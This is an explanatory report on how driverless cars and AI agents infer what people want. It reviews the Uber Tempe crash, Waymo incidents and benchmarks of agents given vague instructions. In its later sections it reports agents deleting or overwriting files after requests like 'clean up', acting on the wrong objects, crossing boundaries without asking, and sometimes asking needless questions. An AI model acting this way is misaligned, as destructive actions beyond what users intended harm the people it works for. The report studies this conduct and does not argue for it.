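The reward partly explains this. A pedestrian that is hit loses 120 points and misses the 40 it would have earned by arriving. Waiting 800 seconds would lose it the same total, so it should accept a 1% risk of being hit to save eight seconds. Training also gives later rewards less weight, which makes the pedestrian even more impatient. Developers could raise the penalty for being hit, but they would then have to check that the pedestrian still hesitates and crosses like a person.

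The larger problem for the question of who goes first is that the model pedestrian learned among cars that didn't yield to it. Wang and colleagues switched off yielding so that the model couldn't count on it. The cars slowed only for traffic lights, congestion and one another. When the researchers trained the model further in slower, lighter traffic with more yielding, it hesitated and retreated less often. The model can therefore adapt to drivers who give way, but the tests don't show that it would respond like a real person to a car that slows down to find out what the pedestrian wants to do.

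## What has happened between driverless cars and people on real streets?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

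### Why the car didn't foresee the crossing

The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. With the half-second delay and the firm but tolerable braking assumed earlier, it would have needed about 77 metres to stop. It was that far from the point of impact roughly four seconds before the collision, so the software had about a second and a half to work out where the woman was going.

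Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its type. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored all the object's earlier positions. It put objects it couldn't identify into a class called "other", which had no goal, and treated them as stationary.

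| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
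| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the car's software relabeled her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. When the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that she would travel along the road instead. This was a much cruder failure than misreading someone who hesitates. If the software had kept all her positions and predicted that she would continue moving the same way, it would probably have predicted in time that she would be in the car's lane.

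Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design didn't account for jaywalkers, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

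Uber had also worried about false alarms, so when the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. By then the car couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and it hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB named a human failure as the probable cause. The operator was looking down towards her phone from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, rarely checked videos of its operators, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software drove. These decisions explain why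 nothing caught the software's error, but the error came from how the software predicted paths.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 88 metres away and stopped in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other encounters, because Uber made the changes with this crash in mind.

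### Robotaxis at crosswalks

Six years later, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* had a different complaint, that robotaxis in San Francisco didn't stop for him at a crosswalk. To test them, he would step onto a marked crosswalk on his street, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that drove past (summarised in Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*).

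Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. He objected that a prediction shouldn't override a law meant to protect pedestrians. His method could also produce the kind of prediction described earlier, which comes true only because the car acts on it. This is because someone who steps out and then waits to see what the car will do looks much like someone who is letting it pass.

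Fowler's test can't show whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers at yielding. It found a dozen failures, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the number of cars that stopped. Human drivers also fail to yield, as they did in 13% of the encounters filmed in Austin.

In 2025 Waymo made its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for expanding the service in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo let him cross first but startled him by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

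A car can become more assertive because its forecasts have improved, or because it acts on the same forecasts with less caution. A pedestrian can't tell which, but Waymo might be able to by comparing how often its forecasts were right before and after the change.

Fines give human drivers a reason to yield, but they had little effect on robotaxis. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but California police couldn't ticket a car without a driver. Bindley reported in December that the law was about to change.

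Complaints continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found that Waymo cars had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency crews. *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, records that a robotaxi narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. Such reports show that robotaxis have close calls, but not how often, or how often human drivers have them on the same streets.

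### What a stopped car means to other people

For "The Halting Problem", Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied these encounters using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. They examined individual sequences in depth (University of Copenhagen, 2023), which suits studying how one movement leads to the next.

According to *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024), road users combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. A car that slows well short of a pedestrian at the kerb is offering to let her cross, and she accepts by stepping out. If the car creeps forward before she steps out, she may take that as a request to let it through, or as a sign that the offer no longer stands.

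In the same article, first published by The Conversation, Brown describes how driverless cars tend to stop in the road whenever their software detects a possible problem. Other people can't see why the car has stopped. The woman could reasonably take the stop as an offer to let her cross, even if the car stopped because of a cardboard box. If the software then classifies the box as harmless, the car may start moving just as she steps out. It should still brake for her, but she has learned that a stopped car may not be yielding.

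Brown's later project concentrates on timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that drivers show their intentions by varying their speed, and that computers struggle with this kind of social interaction.

YouTube videos can't show how common such misunderstandings are, because people tend to upload drives they find striking. The footage in "The Halting Problem" also predates Waymo's more assertive driving, so some of the faults may no longer occur.

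Driverless cars still have a habit of stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymos froze in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. Drivers at a busy four-way stop settle the order partly by watching who starts to move. A car that waits too long there can hold up the others, and because a fleet runs the same software, this can happen at many junctions at once.

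Other cautious manoeuvres can also do harm. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

There is little public evidence on whether pedestrians exploit the cars' caution, as game theory predicts. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* (2024) relays the accounts of four Waymo passengers harassed on the street. In one case, a man who seemed to be holding a knife tried to get into the car. The harassers were targeting the passengers rather than trying to go first. Ludwick's remark about passive cars fits the theory better, but his example was a car stuck behind a delivery truck. Operators could check their own recordings to see whether people in neighbourhoods with many robotaxis step out with less time to spare.

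### People who direct traffic

A police officer directing traffic by hand can require a car to do something normally illegal, such as driving through a red light. The car must recognise who has that authority, what the gesture means and how long the instruction applies.

One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for such signals. The wording suggests that the cars noticed the officer and stopped, then set off again too early. An officer's signal to stop holds until she gives another, even if she turns to face other traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person isn't a police officer. A school crossing guard poses much the same problem. School buses, which also stop other traffic, have caused trouble too. EVMagz mentions that Waymo planned a voluntary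 software recall over how its cars behaved near them.

The best example of a failure to infer intention comes from a "traffic break" on a Californian freeway. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down because an officer weaving with lights flashing plainly doesn't want anyone to pass. In November 2026, a Waymo tried to overtake during a traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers.

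Hogan didn't need a rule for traffic breaks because he could guess what the officer was trying to achieve. The Waymo may have treated the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle to get past, though confirming that would require its logs. In Tempe, too, the car had detected someone but misjudged where they were going or why.

The construction zones were a different problem. The recall notice, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, blames the cars for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Cones have no intentions, so this is mainly a failure to recognise what they mark off. It still put road workers at risk, and it persisted through several attempts to fix it:

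- In May, Waymos drove into active construction zones. A passenger on Highway 101 said that his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).
- In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.
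- Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo updated the software on 6 November.
- On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department as citing both the construction zones and the traffic break. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the incursion by three cars to 5 November, a day before the update. If the recall notice's date is right, the update failed within three days. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. It says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

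### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's cars have a very good safety record. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes that caused an injury with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
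|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records and cover ordinary passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises them to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This national estimate may not fit these cities, but without the correction Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes overall and 89% fewer involving pedestrians.

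Seven pedestrian crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain such a large gap. Even if the cars' long-run average over this distance were 14, that would still be 85% below the human figure.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using crash reports that federal rules require and outsiders can check. Waymo reports that an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and was accepted for publication in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

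These figures are strong evidence that the cars seldom injure pedestrians, but much weaker evidence of how well the cars infer what pedestrians want. Suppose two cars each meet 1,000 people at the kerb, of whom 180 are about to step out. One predicts perfectly and stops only for those 180. The other can't predict what people will do, so it stops for everyone. Neither hits anybody, so a crash rate doesn't reflect the second car's 820 needless stops, which waste about 48 minutes at three and a half seconds each.

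A car that seldom yields can also have a clean record, as long as people wait for it. When the Waymos drove past Fowler, his caution helped prevent a collision. In the statistics, those encounters look the same as ones in which a car stopped and let someone cross.

Pedestrians noticed that Waymo's cars had become more assertive, but the rate at which the cars injure pedestrians has stayed far below that of human drivers. When Bindley described the change in December 2025, Waymo gave its total distance as 100 million miles, so the cars have driven perhaps 170 million since. Even if all seven pedestrian crashes had happened in those later miles, the rate would be about 88% below the human benchmark. The crash rate doesn't show whether the cars became good enough at reading people to be bolder safely, people learned to keep out of their way, or the cars brake so quickly that some wrong guesses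 do no harm.

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. The cars may be too cautious and stop when nobody expects them to, but the share would also be high if they had eliminated most other kinds of crash. The figures don't show which vehicle ran into which.

The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it leaves out the toddler in the crosswalk, the 11 incursions into closed lanes and anyone who fell while jumping out of the way.

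A self-driving car that brakes quickly before hitting someone may still have failed to anticipate the danger. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo that braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck a child, who then walked to the pavement. Waymo estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car's fast braking removed most of the force of the impact. But the comparison seems to start both drivers at the same speed, and a driver who expected children to run out near a school might already have been going more slowly.

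To measure how well robotaxis judge pedestrians' intentions, researchers would need to count how often the cars yield to people who want to cross, how often they stop for people who don't, and how often someone has to step back. Haddad and Bhat filmed human drivers for this kind of study in Austin, where Waymo's cars have now driven 21 million miles, so the same method could compare robotaxis with human drivers at the same junctions. Video alone wouldn't show whether someone who stayed on the kerb had wanted to cross, but interviewers could ask people just after a robotaxi passes them.

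## How should intent inference be tested in general-purpose agents?

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up" her team's shared folder, then goes into a meeting. She may want the files sorted, the old ones archived or the duplicates deleted. The agent faces much the same problem as the car approaching the woman at the kerb. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development to get agents to pursue the goals users would most want.

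### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A user who edits her instruction is like a pedestrian who changes her mind about crossing through a gap in traffic. If the user stops replying, she may be thinking, satisfied or away from her screen, and the agent can't tell which, just as a car can't tell why a pedestrian is standing still.

The biggest difference between AI agents and self-driving cars is that an agent can ask users what they want, while a car can only slow down and watch the pedestrian. Researchers can also ask users what they wanted.

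A user also has many more possible aims than a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. She may not settle on one until she sees the agent's first attempt, so a test that sets the right answer in advance leaves out part of the problem.

In traffic, the pedestrian's action is visible within seconds, but a user may never learn that an agent guessed their intent wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files. Where the reports showed whether the user knew, 83% of users noticed the damage at once, 10% later and 8% remained unaware. People rarely report damage that nobody has noticed, so the true share of unaware users is probably higher.

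Mistakes also differ in how easily people can undo them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. An agent can therefore act on a guess more often than a car can, provided it recognises which actions can't be undone.

### How researchers test agents now

Many recent tests start from a task with a known correct result and then make the instruction worse. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting who may open a directory. Each task had one complete version and six that left the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. The researchers paired five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.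 For each of the 20,160 runs, they recorded separately whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the intended restrictions.

| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

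The last row partly reflects the study's design. Huang and colleagues held agents to restrictions that nobody had told them about, so an agent could comply only by asking or by happening to avoid the forbidden tools. Agents asked in only 8.5–10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, either, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing the task. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the completion rate for tasks with a missing goal from 13.8% to 38.0%.

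In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine software-maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project. They worded each instruction in 32 ways and kept the surroundings the same. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and correct, and 10% affected the wrong object. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 9% of such runs were safe and correct, and 75% affected the wrong object.

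Agents crossed a boundary in 27–46% of all runs. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 55.8–67.8%, counts only runs in which the agent acted. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents ran without asking for approval of each step, so these rates are a poor guide to how the strongest agents behave under supervision.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adds a user who can answer the agent's questions. Its 516 tasks take place in simulated shopping, email and music apps, and each requires the agent to consult the user. For example, the agent might have to return "the shirt I bought last week" when the user bought several. A language model plays the user from a list of questions and answers, and answers only if the agent's question matches one on the list.

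Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. Both models have stronger successors, but the control runs still show that most of the difficulty lay in finding out what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when the prompt contained all the missing facts, but only 12.8% when the simulated user refused to help.

Another kind of test uses short stories to check whether a model can apply what it has inferred about someone's mind. In one story from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues' *SimpleToM* (2024), a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. *SimpleToM* contains 1,147 such stories, and a later version of the paper includes GPT-5, released in 2025.

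| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether that was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 15% means GPT-4o consistently judged people as if they knew what only the reader had been told.

### What agents and users do in practice

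Anthropic has published field data on Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. With experience, users seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

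Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures cover only one company's product, and Claude itself classified its reasons for stopping.

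People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a misunderstanding. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% people changed the requirements partway through. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes a clearer case of misunderstanding. A user asked for a change to a README file, which describes a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

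### What the driving research suggests

The driving studies support eight requirements for testing agents. Researchers have tried some of them on agents, while others are still mainly inferences from driving.

| Requirement | Reason from driving | Tried on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Score inference and action separately | Most people who wanted to cross didn't cross in front of the car | Yes, mainly with short stories |
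| Report undecided cases apart | An "unsure" label doesn't show whether the person was undecided or hard to read | Partly |
| Give base rates | Always predicting the commoner outcome can score well | Partly |
| Check that inferences are stable | Predictions about one pedestrian changed from moment to moment | Yes |
| Remove clues left by someone who knew the answer | The human driver's braking gave away the outcome | Partly |
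| Let the person respond | Errors on recordings were a poor guide to driving | Yes, mainly with simulated users |
| Count needless interruptions | Crash rates don't include needless stops | Partly |
| Test announced plans for overtrust | People stepped out on a false signal | Only in related studies |

### Separating inference from action

The evidence from agents for scoring the recognition and application of mental states separately is strong on some tests and weak on others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.5% on the SimpleToM questions, but scored 99.4% on recognising what a person knew and 28.9% on predicting her behaviour. On a second set of stories, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third set, one model did better at applying mental states than at recognising them.

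Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models. Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleToM and got 88.1% and 38.5%, so the size of the gap probably depends on how researchers pose and score the questions.

Predicting what Mary will do is also different from working for her. *BASIS* (2026) comes closer to testing how well an agent works for someone, because it checks whether the agent notices when a request rests on a mistaken belief instead of simply carrying it out.

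Measuring an agent's inference can change what it does next. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what a person knew, its accuracy in predicting the person's behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. If researchers stop an agent halfway through a task to ask what the user wants, they may improve the behaviour they are trying to measure, so they should ask a separate copy of the agent instead.

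Intent inference is harder to test when the user hasn't decided what she wants. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague research requests into three groups: asking, stating an assumption and continuing, or showing no sign of noticing the vagueness. Ji and colleagues separate questions from refusals and from runs in which the agent only analysed or planned. Both schemes classify the agent's behaviour without recording whether the user had made up her mind.

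In the tests by Huang, Ji and Chen and their colleagues, the user always has a definite answer, even if the agent doesn't know it. Researchers could add users who haven't decided what they want and score whether the agent offers them useful options. Showing such a user two ways to arrange the folder would help her more than asking what she prefers.

### When is a question worth asking?

A test can't show that an agent asks too many questions if every task requires one. All of Chen and colleagues' tasks do, and their main score doesn't penalise extra questions, because some are reasonable. In Ji and colleagues' test, only two of the 32 wordings fully state both the action and the target. The share of unclear instructions in either test is not an estimate of how often real instructions are unclear.

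Real sessions could provide that base rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 of them from 1,639 software projects. Researchers would still need careful rules for labelling what users meant. For example, the labelling prompt in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a question as a correction if it casts doubt on one of the agent's choices, which includes objections politely phrased as questions.

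How often an agent asks for clarification is a poor measure of its judgement. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, on tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But an agent can ask often and still ask about the wrong things. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

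*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested the effect of extra questions by requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one in each of 296 tasks adapted to different kinds of user. Without this requirement, the model had asked questions in 38% of the tasks. The requirement raised the average number of steps from 28 to 38 without measurably improving the average completion score, which went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the extra questions didn't help because the model had already been asking where it mattered most.

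Two existing measures come closer to what is needed. *CLEAT* (2026) scores whether an agent asks about vague instructions and doesn't ask about complete ones. Methods that asked about vague instructions equally often could differ substantially on this score. *LHAW* (2026) calculates how much performance improves per question asked. Neither measure, as described, includes the damage from a wrong guess.

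### Scoring a clean-up

The shared folder example illustrates two of the requirements. "Clean up" is realistic wording. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) links 31 of the cases it classifies (36%) to phrases such as "clean up" and "only the final version", which led agents to delete or overwrite originals. In a test case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the user wanted only a list of old files she might remove later, but the agent deleted files. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) warns of a similar risk when an agent has to guess what counts as a "large file".

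Suppose a user wants her files sorted into subfolders and nothing deleted. Researchers can score inference and action separately by using two copies of the agent. They give the first copy her message and the folder, and ask how likely each possible aim is. It answers 60% for sorting, 30% for archiving and 10% for deleting duplicates. The second copy does the work and deletes the duplicates. The agent made a reasonable inference but acted against it.

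A different agent might estimate a 70% chance that the user wants the duplicates deleted, but only move them to a separate folder for her to review. It would have misread her but done little harm. Both agents would pass a test that checked only whether the original folder was tidier.

Tests must also count both needless questions and wrong actions. For example, an agent might get 100 requests to clean up a folder. In 40 of them, something in the folder shows what the user wants, such as a note on how the team files its work. In the other 60, the user is equally likely to want the files sorted, archived or deleted. A question takes a minute of the user's time and always gets a clear answer. A "selective" agent asks in 48 of the 60 unclear cases and four of the 40 clear ones.

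| Agent | Wrong clean-ups | Needless questions | Time lost if a mistake takes an hour to fix | Time lost if it takes two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 40 | 0 | 2,400 min | 80 min |
| Always asks | 0 | 40 | 100 min | 100 min |
| Selective | 8 | 4 | 532 min | 68 min |

The agent that always asks does best when mistakes take a long time to fix, despite its 40 needless questions, while the selective agent does best when they are quick to fix. The result also depends on how many requests are unclear. If only five requests in 100 were unclear and a mistake took an hour to fix, the selective agent would lose about 54 minutes, compared with 100 for the agent that always asks and 200 for the one that never asks.

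The numbers are invented, but as with the car's choice to slow down and watch, the more harm a mistake would do, the less doubt is needed to justify a question. The agents in Ji and colleagues' test didn't behave that way. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but not when the stakes were higher.

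### Changes of mind and leftover clues

Tests of stability are easier to build for agents than for cars, because whoever writes a test conversation knows which message changed the user's goal, while nobody knows exactly when a filmed pedestrian changed her mind.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) turns single requests into conversations in which the user's goal changes along the way. The last message returns to the original request, so the original automatic check can still score the result. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), users replace or withdraw goals during the conversation. The test keeps a withdrawn goal only if following it would change the score, so trivial slips in wording don't count as failures.

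An agent can also respond to a change that the user never made. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had users suggest a change and then reject it. Merely mentioning the rejected change could derail the task. A good report would therefore give both how often the agent follows real changes and how often a rejected suggestion derails the task.

An agent can also hold on to an inference for too long. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user who wants a to-do file deleted says, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent saves a note that she prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. It has turned her impatience over one chore into a standing instruction, which could affect what it does when a mistake matters more.

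Agents also behave inconsistently across runs of the same task. In Huang and colleagues' runs with incomplete instructions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%. Repeated runs help to expose successes that came from lucky guesses.

Leftover clues are the agent equivalent of the human driver's braking. When a researcher deletes a detail from a complete instruction, a file name, tool description or error message may still give it away. When writing their tasks, Huang and colleagues compared these names, descriptions and messages across versions to see what information remained. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of tasks without the user's help. This is a useful measure of what guesswork and leftover clues can achieve, and other tests should report the equivalent figure.

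Researchers could also borrow the method of swapping speeds between traffic scenes. They could give the agent the same message and folder many times while varying what the user wants. An agent that didn't ask the user could do no better than always guessing the most common aim, so a higher score would mean the test was leaking the answer.

### How realistic are simulated users?

A fixed recording can't answer the agent's questions, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

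The simulators were wordier and more polite than real customers, and tended to volunteer details that people leave out. GPT-4o is one example:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These differences matter because an agent most needs to infer intent when messages are terse and incomplete. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real users behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

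The choice of user simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

People from four countries also did 18 of the tasks with the agent. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of these changes are due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the task would probably look easier on a second try with any user.

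Simulated users also represented some people worse than others. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

Chen and colleagues' simulated user is more tightly controlled. They judged four of 312 replies to be wrong, and GPT-5.5's score stayed between 39.2% and 44.5% when they changed the model that played the user. That makes the test repeatable. However, they checked only whether a person with the same facts would answer similarly, and didn't compare the simulator with real people doing the tasks.

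Even in the studies with people, participants played customers whose goals the researchers had assigned, so they weren't working out what they wanted as they went along. To study that, researchers would need to let people bring their own work and to ask them about their aims before, during and after it.

Users' verdicts would also help check automatic marking. Zhou and colleagues found that when conversations failed the automatic check, people still considered 70.6% of them successful. When conversations passed, people considered 33% of them unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users can be wrong too, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, so a test should report both verdicts.

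### Do announced plans make users careless?

Many agents describe their plan before they act, much as an external display shows that a car will yield. A user has longer to read a plan than the few seconds a pedestrian gets, but reading it helps only if the user spots what is wrong. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, some participants didn't notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that letting a model refine its plan could raise people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was right.

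Both studies concern flawed plans, which a careful reader could catch. In the Leeds experiment with the false signal, the message was clear but the car did something else. Similarly, an agent could announce that it will move the duplicates to an archive but delete them instead, which a user couldn't catch by reading the plan, however carefully.

Researchers could adapt the Leeds design by having people supervise an agent working in a test folder containing nothing of value. The agent's announcements would be accurate 18 times and then wrong once, while a comparison group would see no announcements. The main measure would be how many people in each group check the folder before the deletion becomes permanent, since trust ratings wouldn't show whether anyone had looked.

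## How should agents be trained to infer what people want?

Programs that predict pedestrians' behaviour run into three problems in training. The labels only approximate intention, the programs learn shortcuts, and once they control a car, they change the behaviour they predict. Developers face all three when they train an agent to handle requests such as "clean up the shared folder".

Whether an agent's work is labelled a success also depends on where the label comes from. Suppose an agent sorts a user's folder but deletes duplicates she wanted to keep. She hasn't noticed, so she leaves the result alone and gives it a thumbs-up because it looks tidy. If the label comes from her behaviour or her rating, the job counts as a success. It counts as a failure only if the label comes from her goal, which was to sort the files without deleting any, and she may never have typed that goal.

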